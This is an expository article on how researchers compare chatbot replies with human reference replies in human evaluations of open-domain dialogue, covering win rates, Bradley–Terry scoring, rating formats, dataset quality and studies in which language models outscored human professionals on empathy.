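# Comparing chatbot replies with human replies side by side: design choices and biases in human evaluation of open-domain dialogue

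## What a side-by-side comparison with a human reply is

Open-domain dialogue is conversation with no fixed task or topic, unlike booking a flight or answering a set question. Researchers often test chatbots on it with a side-by-side, or pairwise, comparison, in which they show people part of a conversation with two possible next replies and ask which is better. One reply may be what a person wrote at that point, known as the reference reply or gold turn.

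In an invented test item, someone writes that they finally got an allotment after two years on the waiting list. A friend asks what they will grow. They answer that they will mostly grow tomatoes, but that it is already July and the neighbours think that is too late. The friend's next turn is missing, and there are three candidates for it.

| Reply | Source (hidden from the rater) |
|---|---|
| Congratulations! July isn't too late at all: in warm weather tomatoes go from seed to ripe fruit in about three weeks. Which varieties are you thinking of? | Chatbot X |
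| I like tomatoes. What do you do for a living? | Chatbot Y |
| ha, my dad planted his in July once. we ate green tomato chutney till easter | Human |

A rater sees the conversation and two of these replies, answers a question such as "Which of these would you rather get as the next message?", and picks one or declares a tie. The three replies make three pairs, so a full test of this item takes three comparisons.

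### From a dataset to a count

The researcher starts with held-out conversations, which the chatbots did not see in training, because a chatbot that had seen them could reproduce the human reply. They then cut each conversation off at some point. Everything before the cut is the context, and what the person said next is the reference reply.

Sometimes the source conversations contain no human replies to use in the comparison. *ChatEval* (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019), a public toolkit for comparing chatbots, used 200 messages that people had typed to earlier bots, leaving out those too short or too ambiguous to answer. Only bots had replied to these messages, so the team collected human replies. They preferred these messages to Twitter posts or film subtitles because the people who wrote them knew they were talking to a chatbot, as the eventual users would.

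Each chatbot gets the same context and produces one reply. The researcher removes the names, shuffles the order and sends the item to several raters. In ChatEval, three crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) judged every item, so 200 items gave 600 judgements and cost $7.20 including fees. Sedoc and colleagues chose direct comparison over scores on a scale because, on data from an earlier competition, nearly all the systems had scored within one standard deviation of each other, too close to tell them apart.

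The routine has changed little since. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) describes the same precautions, hidden identities and random order, for human raters comparing single replies. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) also includes the human reply in the comparison. For each of 20 conversations, two raters saw three unlabelled replies in shuffled order, two from versions of a chatbot and one from the original human speaker, and ranked them from 1 (best) to 3. The human replies had an average rank of 1.35, compared with 2.23 and 2.25 for the two chatbot versions. With 20 conversations and two raters, one of them an author, the test could not distinguish between the chatbot versions, but the human replies' lead was statistically significant. Human replies do not always win such comparisons, and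 the result depends a good deal on the quality of the human replies in the dataset.

### Why researchers ask people at all

A faster and cheaper alternative to using human raters is to treat the reference reply as the right answer and count how many words the chatbot's reply shares with it. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, and ROUGE, one from summarisation, do this in slightly different ways.

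A conversation rarely has one right answer. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning their wedding. One of them says the airline is offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package, but stops before naming the destination. Five language models wrote the next line, and between them they suggested the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. All five destinations are acceptable, but if one were used as the reference, the other four would look like failures.

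Word overlap can also give a bad reply a high score. Zhang and Traum use the reference "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." A reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" contradicts the reference and barely makes sense, but it gets a BLEU score of 89 out of 100 because eight of its nine words match. The natural reply "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip" scores 3 against a similar reference, "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually".

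The number of good replies depends on the kind of conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 open-ended questions, and two to each of 100 turns from conversations with a practical aim, such as tutoring or customer service. GPT-4o then judged the two replies to be similar in content in 93% of the practical cases and 74% of the open-ended ones. Subasic and colleagues regard such figures as underestimates, because sampling twice from a model adds randomness. But two replies from one model are probably more alike than replies from two people, so 74% may well be too high for human conversation.

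In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured how badly scoring replies against a single reference can mislead. They took 1,000 test conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, and cut each at every possible turn, which gave 6,740 contexts. Crowdworkers wrote four more replies to each context. The team then scored replies from four chatbots of the period, along with a human reply, once against the original reference alone and once against several references. With several references, a reply's score was its match with the one it resembled most.

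| Measure | Human, one reference | Best chatbot, one reference | Human, several references | Best chatbot, several references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.304 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.482 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.765 |

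With one reference, the human reply scored below three of the four chatbots on all of these measures. With several references, it came first on the four measures that compare words and a close second on the two that compare embeddings (numerical representations of the meaning of words). The human reply probably scored low with one reference because chatbots of that time tended to give bland replies built from common words, which share a little with almost any reference, while one specific human remark may share nothing with another.

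Using more reference replies improved the measures, but they still matched human ratings poorly. Gupta and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate 500 replies for appropriateness. The rank correlation between those ratings and BLEU-2 rose from 0.025 with one reference to 0.21 with several, and no measure they tried reached 0.3. Newer systems are even harder to separate this way. *RECOM* (2026) scored five open-source language models on 11,528 questions from Reddit, again with several references per question. On the simplest form of BLEU, all five scored between 21.1% and 22.6%, and the top model depended on which variant of BLEU was used. Replies randomly paired with the wrong question scored 15.6% to 17.6%, so BLEU distinguished relevant replies from irrelevant ones but did little to separate the models.

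This is why human raters are used, and using them also changes the role of the reference reply. An overlap measure treats the reference as the correct answer, whereas in a side-by-side comparison it is one of the competing replies, and a rater may prefer something quite unlike it. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* describes a test that looks much the same on screen but asks raters for a different judgement. Five raters saw the human turn next to a machine's, without being told the source of either, and judged how similar the two were in content and style and whether the machine's turn was reasonable. The similarity ratings measure closeness to one person's reply, which is not the same as quality.

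The same work reports a problem with pairwise judgement. In pilot studies, raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, because to them a reply either made sense or did not. The team concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and settled on a yes-or-no question. This objection is weaker for preference, since people can like one sensible reply better than another, but it is a good reason to let raters declare a tie.

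### Win rate and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual summary of the votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a system's reply. Readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret it, because that choice can move a system from above 50% to below it. Suppose that of 600 judgements between chatbot X and the human reply, 270 go to the chatbot, 210 go to the human, and 120 are ties. If ties are left out, the chatbot's win rate is 270/480, or 56%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 330/600, or 55%. If ties stay in the total but don't count as wins, it is 270/600, or 45%.

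The win rate also depends on whether evaluators count replies or conversations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, allowed no ties and defined the win rate as x/(x+y), for x wins and y losses. In one of their comparisons, a chatbot won 82% of the votes when they counted each reply separately. It won 93% of the conversations when they gave each conversation to the system that had won more of its turns.

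Many papers report strengths from a Bradley–Terry model instead of raw win rates. The model gives each system a single number, its strength, and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give 1/(1 + 1), an even chance. If a is 0.25 higher than b, exp(−0.25) is about 0.78, and 1/1.78 is about 0.56. So the 56% win rate above, with ties left out, corresponds to a strength gap of about 0.25. Adding ten to both strengths doesn't change the win probability, because it depends only on the gap. For two systems, the model just expresses the win rate in another form. It becomes useful when there are many systems and not every pair has been compared.

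### Fixed contexts, live chat and Turing tests

In the allotment item, the conversation was over before any chatbot saw it. Smith and colleagues contrast such fixed-context tests with live chat, where a person and the system develop the conversation together. Fixed contexts give every system the same problem, and other researchers can reuse them. They also make it easy to compare a system's reply with a human one, because the human reply already exists, whereas in live chat nobody has answered the user's message in advance. *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (2025) describes a live test of a shopping assistant in which testers typed their own message, received two anonymous replies, both from machines, and chose one or a tie.

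Comparing replies to a fixed context doesn't show how a chatbot copes with its own earlier turns. If raters see only one message, they won't notice that a system tells the same anecdote every third message. Smith and colleagues used a hybrid method that reveals some of these problems. Crowdworkers chatted with a bot, chose between two candidate replies at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. Win rates tended to be close to 50% in the first turn or two, which were mostly greetings, and the stronger system's advantage appeared later. Single replies are still informative, though. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), which used simulated users instead of people, the ranking of assistants by single replies had a correlation of 0.86 with how often their conversations resolved the user's problem.

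In a Turing test, the judge has to say which of two partners is human, regardless of which one they like more. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports experiments in which people chatted with a person and a language model at the same time. GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, attributed its success to human-like mistakes, which raters are unlikely to look for when choosing the better reply.

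Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used a display very close to a side-by-side comparison. The judge typed a question in Finnish and saw two answers together, one from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on the style of the language, especially slang, were wrong more often than right. A rater could easily judge the chutney joke to be the human reply and still prefer chatbot X, or be wrong about who wrote the joke and like it best.

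### Where bias can enter

Almost every part of the allotment item could affect the vote. The human reply is a throwaway joke, and a different person might have written something warmer or duller. The rater may see two replies or all three, and may have to pick one or score each. Raters may answer "Which would you rather get?" differently from "Which is more helpful?" One reply has to come first, and the order may matter. Chatbot X's reply is longer, tidier and friendlier than the others. It also contains a false statement, since tomatoes need months to go from seed to fruit, and a rater who has never grown any may not notice the error. Another group of raters might vote differently, and how ties are treated can decide who wins.

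## The human reference reply and why chatbots can beat it

The human reply in the allotment item is a joke about green tomato chutney. A friend who knows the writer's dad might love it. A rater who knows none of them sees a lower-case remark that offers no congratulations and asks no question, next to a chatbot reply that does both. If chatbot X wins, the result depends partly on its own reply and partly on which human reply happened to be in the dataset.

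Researchers rarely have better material to choose from. People don't record most of their everyday conversations. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) points out that privacy and legal concerns limit the use of those that are recorded, such as text messages. Unless someone writes the reference replies for the test, they therefore come from public forums, language-teaching websites or strangers paid to chat with each other.

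### Where the replies come from

Reddit offers the most text. Users can reply to any comment, including other replies, so any path down a thread can be treated as a conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, collected 147 million of these exchanges from 2005 to 2017. They removed replies that contained web links or offensive language, or little besides very common phrases, but filters like these can't catch in-jokes. The people who wrote the comments had read the rest of the thread and often knew the forum's habits. They were also free to be hasty, sarcastic or off topic. Raters see only a few lines of the thread and have to guess the rest. One rater in the DialoGPT evaluation objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human. It is a stock internet phrase meaning that the writer has only just learned something.

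DailyDialog, which supplied the test conversations for Gupta's work on several references, is much tidier. *DailyDialog* (2017) gathered 13,118 dialogues from websites where learners of English practise everyday conversation. The speakers keep to one topic and finish after about eight turns of some 15 words each, in language more formal than people use on Twitter. A stranger can follow all of it, which suits a rating task. But these are practice dialogues, and nobody in them needs anything from the other person. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a caller who tells a 911 operator about a break-in. The operator's next line, which serves as the reference reply, is "When was this break-in?" They also list other valid replies, including questions about whether anyone is hurt and whether the intruder is still in the house. A real operator would surely ask one of those first, and a chatbot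 that did so would deserve to beat the reference.

In other datasets, crowdworkers wrote replies with extra material in front of them. For PersonaChat and its extended version, ConvAI2, pairs of workers got to know each other in character. Each had a persona of about five sentences written by someone else, with details such as owning a parrot named Tasha. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one worker plays an apprentice who wants to learn about a topic, and the other plays a wizard who receives a short Wikipedia passage at each turn and uses it to reply. Workers in both datasets sometimes mention a fact because the task supplied it, even though nobody would bring it up in ordinary conversation. A mention of Tasha will seem random to raters who haven't seen the persona, while those who have may judge how well the reply uses the persona rather than whether they would like to receive it.

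Someone who writes a reply specially for a test, as people did for ChatEval, has none of these distractions. They have the same context as the chatbot and know that readers will judge this one message. This makes a measurable difference to the quality of the reply.

### DialoGPT, COSMO and DeepCopy

DialoGPT, a 2019 Microsoft model, is far behind any chatbot people use now. Its evaluation is still useful because it was large, it included human replies, and one version of the model beat them.

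Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 contexts from a Reddit test set and compared the systems two at a time. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of replies on three questions, which gave 6,000 judgements per question for each comparison. The crowdworkers chose which reply was more relevant to the preceding turn, which was more informative and interesting, and which was more likely to come from a human than from a chatbot. They could also choose neutral.

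Human replies were compared with replies from two versions of the model. The plain version, with 345 million parameters, produced a reply directly. For the other version, the same model wrote 16 candidates, and a second model, trained to predict the preceding turn from a reply, scored each candidate by how likely it made that turn. The highest-scoring candidate became the reply. This method favors specific replies, such as one that mentions tomatoes and July, over "I don't know", which can follow almost anything and so gives few clues about what came before.

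| Question | Plain model | Human | Neutral | Reranked model | Human | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 45% | 47% | 9% | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| More informative | 45% | 51% | 4% | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| More likely to be human | 45% | 50% | 4% | 50% | 46% | 4% |

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that the differences between the plain model and the human replies are not statistically significant. Their p-values support this only for relevance (p = 0.055). For the other two questions p is 0.0001 or lower, so the plain model did lose, though not by much.

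The reranked model won on all three questions, including the one about which reply a human had written. Zhang and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that many of the human replies were "erratic or idiosyncratic", or relied on memes that the raters did not know. They also refer back to their argument about automatic scores, that a model learns to produce likely replies, so its output tends to fall near the middle of what people might say, whereas any one person's reply may be far from it.

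The first explanation is convincing, but the second is less so. If typical replies were enough to please raters, the plain model should have beaten the reranked one, which the team had built to avoid such replies. Instead it did worse, and another version that searched for the single most probable reply lost to the plain model by 40% to 50% on relevance. It seems more likely that raters wanted specific replies that they could also understand. The reranked model gave them these, while Reddit users' replies were often specific but hard to understand.

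Length may also have influenced the votes, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Raters preferred the replies in order of average length, longest first: the reranked replies (17.2 words), the human ones (13.1), the plain model's (12.2) and the most-probable version's (11.3). To train the raters and catch careless ones, Zhang and colleagues also used hand-picked examples of good human replies and of replies from an older, weaker chatbot, which they suspect pushed the votes towards the extremes.

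COSMO, from 2022, won by a wider margin against a different sort of human reply. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 1.5 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5, with none from DailyDialog. They then compared its replies with 200 of DailyDialog's own, and had three crowdworkers choose between the two replies in each pair.

| Criterion | COSMO | DailyDialog's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 57% | 43% |
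| Consistent | 55% | 45% |
| Specific | 54% | 46% |
| Overall | 55% | 45% |

All the gaps except the one in specificity were statistically significant. The largest lead was for sounding natural, which is less surprising given that the human replies came from practice material for language learners. Kim and colleagues also compared entire conversations, 300 from each dataset, and raters found the GPT-3.5 conversations more natural than those in DailyDialog or in BlendedSkillTalk, another widely used dataset. COSMO had learned from conversations that raters preferred to the ones it was competing with, so any competent system could probably have achieved a good share of its win.

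In *DEEPCOPY*, Yavuz, Chao and colleagues (2019) found that human replies scored well above those of DeepCopy, a chatbot designed to copy relevant details from a persona into its replies. Three raters scored each reply to 100 ConvAI2 contexts for appropriateness from 1 to 5, with the speaker's persona on screen. The human replies averaged 4.40 and DeepCopy's 3.67. Yavuz and colleagues suggested that the human replies fell short of a perfect score because the dataset is noisy and because even people find it difficult to write a perfect reply.

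They also counted how often the replies drew on the persona. Only 49% of the human replies included a fact from it, and another 27% included some other fact, evidently because a five-sentence persona gave people too little to talk about. Raters gave little credit for using the persona badly. DeepCopy turned the persona line "I walk dogs for a living" into "I have a dog for a living", and the reply scored 1. A simpler model's reply about having a dog named Radar scored 5, although it had nothing to do with the persona.

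The human average of 4.40 is well above 3.67 but still below the top of the scale. A chatbot that reliably wrote replies rated 4.5 would outscore the people in this dataset without being especially good.

### Unsupported human replies

In Wizard of Wikipedia and similar datasets, a further complication is that the human reply often goes beyond the text its writer received. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) trained two students with linguistics backgrounds to check 200 of the wizards' replies against the Wikipedia passages. The students found 19.7% of the replies wholly unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, a total of 62%. When four crowdworkers labelled a sample of 4,000 replies, the total was 74.4%. The totals for two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, were 66.5% and 63.9%.

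Dziri and colleagues counted a reply as unsupported if any of it went beyond what the passage could confirm, "even if it is true in the real world", so the 62% figure does not mean that 62% of the human replies were false. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences all counted, and made up about half of the unsupported replies. The passages averaged only 27 words, so almost any friendly remark would go beyond them.

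One of their examples is a conversation about time-travel stories. The passage explains that such stories often involve changing history. The wizard ignores it and names a Harry Potter book as a favourite, adding that its time travel "breaks zero logical rules". The passage doesn't support this reply, but a person who enjoys the subject might well say it. In another example, someone says they can't find a job, are thinking of retraining as a counsellor, and would like to know what the wizard does. The wizard answers with a definition of marketing. The passage supports every word of the definition, but it is useless as a reply. Dziri and colleagues labelled such replies uncooperative, and they made up 8.5% of the human replies checked.

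How this affects a side-by-side comparison depends on what raters see and what they are asked. The Harry Potter reply should lose to a chatbot that paraphrases the passage if raters can see the passage and are asked about accuracy. It would probably win if they can't see the passage and are asked which message they would rather get. A separate problem is that raters may not notice when an unsupported statement is also false.

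A chatbot's reply can stick more closely to the source than a human's without being better. The same linguistics students checked replies from CTRL, a model designed to favour statements that the passage supports. Only 36% of its replies were unsupported, compared with 62% of people's. But another 42% were supported but uncooperative, mostly because the model copied large parts of the passage regardless of what the other person had said.

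Checking replies against a passage also can't settle whether personal claims are true. A claim to love surfing may be true when a human wizard writes it but is false when a chatbot does. Raters don't know who wrote which reply, so they can't penalize a chatbot for inventing pleasant personal details, and it competes on equal terms with people whose details are real.

### Repairing the reference

One fix is to use several human replies for each context, so that a single odd reply matters less. Gupta and colleagues showed that this improved automatic measures, and it should help a side-by-side test in the same way, though it requires more comparisons. The additional replies are not necessarily better, however. In a quality check on a sample of 100 contexts, crowdworkers rated 92% of the newly collected replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of DailyDialog's originals. The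 workers who wrote the new replies had to produce four different ones for every context, and it is hard to write that many good replies to the same context.

Writing a single reply with more care gave a very different result. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) added one newly written human reply to each of 60 contexts from Topical-Chat and 60 from PersonaChat. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies for overall quality from 1 to 5, with three rating each reply.

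| Reply | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Best chatbot | 2.76 | 3.47 |
| Dataset's own human reply | 4.25 | 4.36 |
| New human reply | 4.80 | 4.80 |

The new replies were rated about half a point higher than the old ones, and they also scored higher on every more specific quality the researchers measured, including how natural and interesting they were. Mehri and Eskenazi think this may be because the new replies were written to be rated one turn at a time, while the original crowdworkers were trying to keep a whole conversation going. A dull reply like "Oh nice, how long have you done that?" may work well in a chat but seem weak on its own.

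Some of the half point may come from writers knowing which qualities would be rated and writing to them. One of these qualities was whether a reply used the fact supplied with the context. The new replies did so 96% of the time in both datasets, compared with 72% for Topical-Chat's originals and 56% for PersonaChat's. But chatbot developers do much the same when they train their systems on people's preferences between single replies, so a human writer who also aims for a high rating is a fairer comparison than one who had a different aim.

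Researchers can also edit the replies they already have. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to rewrite the unsupported replies in part of Wizard of Wikipedia so that they followed the passage and still suited the conversation. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. Checkers found 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies to be supported, compared with 20.9% in an earlier audit of the original dataset.

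The edits solve the problem of support but create new problems for using the replies as a human standard. In one conversation, the apprentice would love to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard loves surfing and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. The edited wizard is "just your virtual bot" and can't surf, is sorry about the sharks, and passes on a fact about waves. The instructions called for this because the aim was to show chatbots how to behave. The edited replies are therefore a person's idea of what a good chatbot would say, which is reasonable to compare a chatbot with but isn't what a person would say. The edits also affected the other speakers' turns, 28.1% of which the workers changed. In this conversation, the apprentice's next line had asked where the wizard likes to surf, so it had to go too.

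It is also unclear whether raters would prefer the edited replies to the originals. The human evaluation in *FaithDial* compared replies from models trained on the edited data with replies from models trained on the original data. Raters found unsupported content in 23% of one model's replies when it was trained on the edited data and in 56% when it was trained on the original, and they scored the replies from the version trained on edited data as more engaging. This is good evidence that the edited data is better for training, but raters did not compare the edited replies themselves with the originals.

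The last option is to drop the human reply. In *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), a language model judged 500 pairs of machine replies without seeing the dataset's own reply, because many replies can be appropriate and showing one could bias the judge towards its wording. This makes sense for comparing two chatbots, but it doesn't show how either compares with a person.

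### Newer models against professionals

Most of the recent comparisons between language models and people concern emotional support and medical advice. They are more informative than the DialoGPT and COSMO results in that many of the human writers had relevant training. Even the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use versions of ChatGPT, Llama and Qwen that their makers have since replaced several times, and current models would probably do at least as well.

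In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered the same posts, and a separate group of raters scored the empathy of each reply. All three models scored higher than the freelancers, though none wrote longer replies on average. The freelancers, who had no word limit, averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and well above the other two models.

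The models usually followed a formula. They restated the person's problem and told them that their feelings made sense, sometimes after expressing sympathy, and then gave advice and information, with more reassurance in between. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that this pattern fitted between 83% and 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the freelancers'. It is evidently a good formula, but someone who rates a single reply can't know that the next person in distress will get much the same one, which a regular user would notice fairly soon.

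In the same work, the human replies differed greatly depending on who wrote them. For a second set of 1,000 posts, Gueorguieva and colleagues took the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words. Of these commenters, 68% shared something from their own lives, compared with 17% of the freelancers and none of the three models in the first study. The models' formula fitted only 6% of the Reddit comments. A test that used Reddit commenters would therefore compare the models with a quite different way of being kind than a test that used freelancers.

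The best-known comparison in medicine is by Ayers and colleagues from 2023. They had ChatGPT answer 195 patient questions that physicians had already answered on a public forum. According to the 2026 review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, according to the November 2026 commentary *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*.

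Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of these questions with 1,454 members of the public. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one answer, rather than comparing answers side by side. ChatGPT's answers again got higher ratings. Ruben and colleagues also had assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot was involved, score the answers on 13 qualities from 1 to 3. The largest difference was in seeming hurried or rushed, where the physicians averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11.

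The physicians were answering strangers on Reddit, anonymously and in their own time, which helps explain why a chatbot could beat their replies. Ruben and colleagues warn that these answers probably don't show fairly how physicians write to their own patients. The researchers also left out answers that asked the patient for more information, because a question implies that the conversation will continue. Only 12 of the 195 original answers did this, so the effect on the scores must have been small. Still, a careful doctor often starts by asking a question, and a test built around one final answer leaves that out.

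Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation, because professionals in other settings mostly haven't done better so far. The 2026 review also describes a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing whether GPT-4 or an expert physician had written them. In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* (November 2025), participating dentists wrote the human answers. The scales differ, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

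| Who wrote the human replies | What raters scored | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired freelancers with a psychology background | Empathy | 3.71 | 4.14 to 4.20 |
| Physicians on a Reddit forum | Empathy | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Expert physicians | Empathy | 2.70 | 4.18 |
| Dentists with over five years' experience | Quality | 1.79 | 3.50 |

People who agree to take part in a study may still put in little effort, and an experienced dentist may think a one-line answer to a standard question is good. The dental team limit their finding to short, standardised written questions. But chatbots come out ahead too often for bad luck with the human writers to be a sufficient explanation. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covers 15 studies of empathy. Chatbots were ahead in 13 of them, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Across the 13 studies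 with usable data, the average lead was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a similar spread for both sides, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen professional's about 73% of the time.

All of these tests used written text, and many of the raters were standing in for the patients. The tests also covered situations where people want a warm, thorough and well-organised message. Casual conversation may be different. A language model's tendency to restate feelings and offer advice is a much bigger advantage when someone is frightened about their heart than when they are talking about tomatoes. In Zhang and Traum's small test, the original human replies easily beat both versions of the chatbot.

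### What a win over the reference means

A finding that raters preferred the chatbot to the human reply can mean that the chatbot's replies are better than the human replies in the dataset or, much more strongly, that they are better than what a capable person would write if they were trying. Readers tend to remember the stronger claim, even though papers often test the weaker one.

DialoGPT and COSMO established only the modest claim. Raters who had not read the thread preferred DialoGPT's reranked replies to Reddit comments, and COSMO beat lines from English practice dialogues. Neither result shows much about how chatbots compare with people in general, and Mehri and Eskenazi's half-point gap suggests how much better people can do when they write for the test.

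To support the ambitious claim, a study needs human writers who are good at the kind of conversation being tested, with time to think and a reason to make an effort. They should see exactly what the chatbot sees, including any persona or source text, and know what the raters will be asked. Gueorguieva and colleagues came fairly close with hired freelancers, and the models still won. So there is decent evidence that single written messages to strangers seem more empathetic when they come from language models than from capable people making an effort. There is very little evidence either way about jokes, small talk or conversations between people who know each other.

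Adding a second human reply, written for the test, is an inexpensive way to check whether a chatbot that beats the dataset's reply also beats other human replies. Suppose raters prefer a chatbot to the dataset's reply 55% of the time, as they did with COSMO, and prefer the new human reply to the dataset's reply 70% of the time (an invented figure). In the Bradley–Terry model, the chatbot is then 0.20 stronger than the dataset's reply, and the new human reply is 0.85 stronger. The new reply is therefore 0.65 stronger than the chatbot, so the chatbot should win only about 34% of direct comparisons with it.

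For the allotment item, this would mean asking someone who grows vegetables to read the conversation and write the best next message they can. They might congratulate the new gardener, say that July is too late for seed, and suggest asking the neighbours for a spare plant. Raters would then compare Chatbot X's reply with one that is equally friendly and also true.

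## How the replies are shown and scored

A researcher with the three allotment replies still has to decide how many a rater sees at once and what the rater does with them. The rater could score each reply separately, choose between two, or rank all three.

### One reply at a time

With separate ratings, the rater sees the conversation and one reply, and scores the reply on a short scale, usually 1 to 5 (a Likert rating). Chatbot X might get a 4, the chutney joke a 3 and chatbot Y a 1. These scores give some idea of how good each reply is. Two bad replies would both get low scores, whereas a side-by-side test would still produce a winner. Separate ratings also scale well, since ten systems need only ten sets of ratings, while comparing every pair takes 45 sets of comparisons.

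A rating of 4 doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, or in every test. Smith and colleagues found that their scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online, so they had to test all their chatbots at the same time. Scores also depend on which other systems are in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes a test in which listeners rated three speech systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores dropped by a full point, and a significant difference between two of them disappeared. A chatbot's 4.1 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a human reply's 4.3 in another.

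Some recent tests show two replies together but ask raters to score each one separately. The instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tell raters that the second reply is there only to help them use the 1-to-5 scale consistently, and that they should expect to give equal scores. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used this format for 50 pairs of texts, with three raters scoring every text, and tested preferences in a separate study of 30 pairs. Separating the two tasks stops a rater's choice of winner from influencing the scores. But only one person judged each of the 30 pairs, so the preference study can't measure agreement between raters.

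There is good evidence that seeing a second text on the screen makes people more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, one at a time and side by side. The same three people judged each translation in both formats. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared a mistake, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%. Agreement between translators improved less. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German.

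Chat replies probably benefit less from side-by-side comparison. Two translations of a sentence should mean the same thing, so a difference between them suggests an error. Chatbot X's reply and the chutney joke have almost nothing in common, so reading the joke won't help a rater notice that tomatoes don't ripen in three weeks.

### Two replies, with or without a tie

A plain side-by-side test records only which reply the rater picked, so an easy choice looks the same as a close one. Researchers can instead offer a graded scale, from "reply A is much better" to "reply B is much better".

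The third format Song and colleagues tried was a graded choice with no error marking. It cost about a third less than marking errors one text at a time, but was worse at picking up subtle differences. Agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, lower than for side-by-side error marking. Song and colleagues suggest that translators found it harder to weigh accuracy and style together without marked errors to guide them. In the allotment item, a rater who does notice the false claim has to weigh it against the congratulations and the friendly question, and the vote doesn't show how they did so.

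A tie option avoids the noise of a forced choice, but raters may also use it to save effort. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters compared short stretches of tutoring by people and by a language model, and could answer "Both are Equal" only when "absolutely necessary". The first four of the 35 raters used the option for no more than two of their 30 pairs on any quality. This is close to a forced choice, so we can't tell from the tie rate how many pairs the raters thought were equally good.

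### All the replies on one screen

A rater who puts the three allotment replies in order makes all three pairwise comparisons on one screen. Ranking five replies gives ten comparisons but takes more effort, and people may not care much about the order of the bottom three. Asking only for the best reply is quicker.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this method in live chat in *FFAEVAL*. They recruited 20 students to evaluate five English and five Chinese dialogue systems. After each message, a student saw replies from all five systems, shuffled and without names, and picked one. The chosen reply then became part of the conversation for every system. Otherwise, a student might ask "Why do you love Michael Jackson?" when the other four systems hadn't mentioned him. The system whose reply was chosen earned a point, and a rating method designed for multiplayer games turned the points into a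 ranking.

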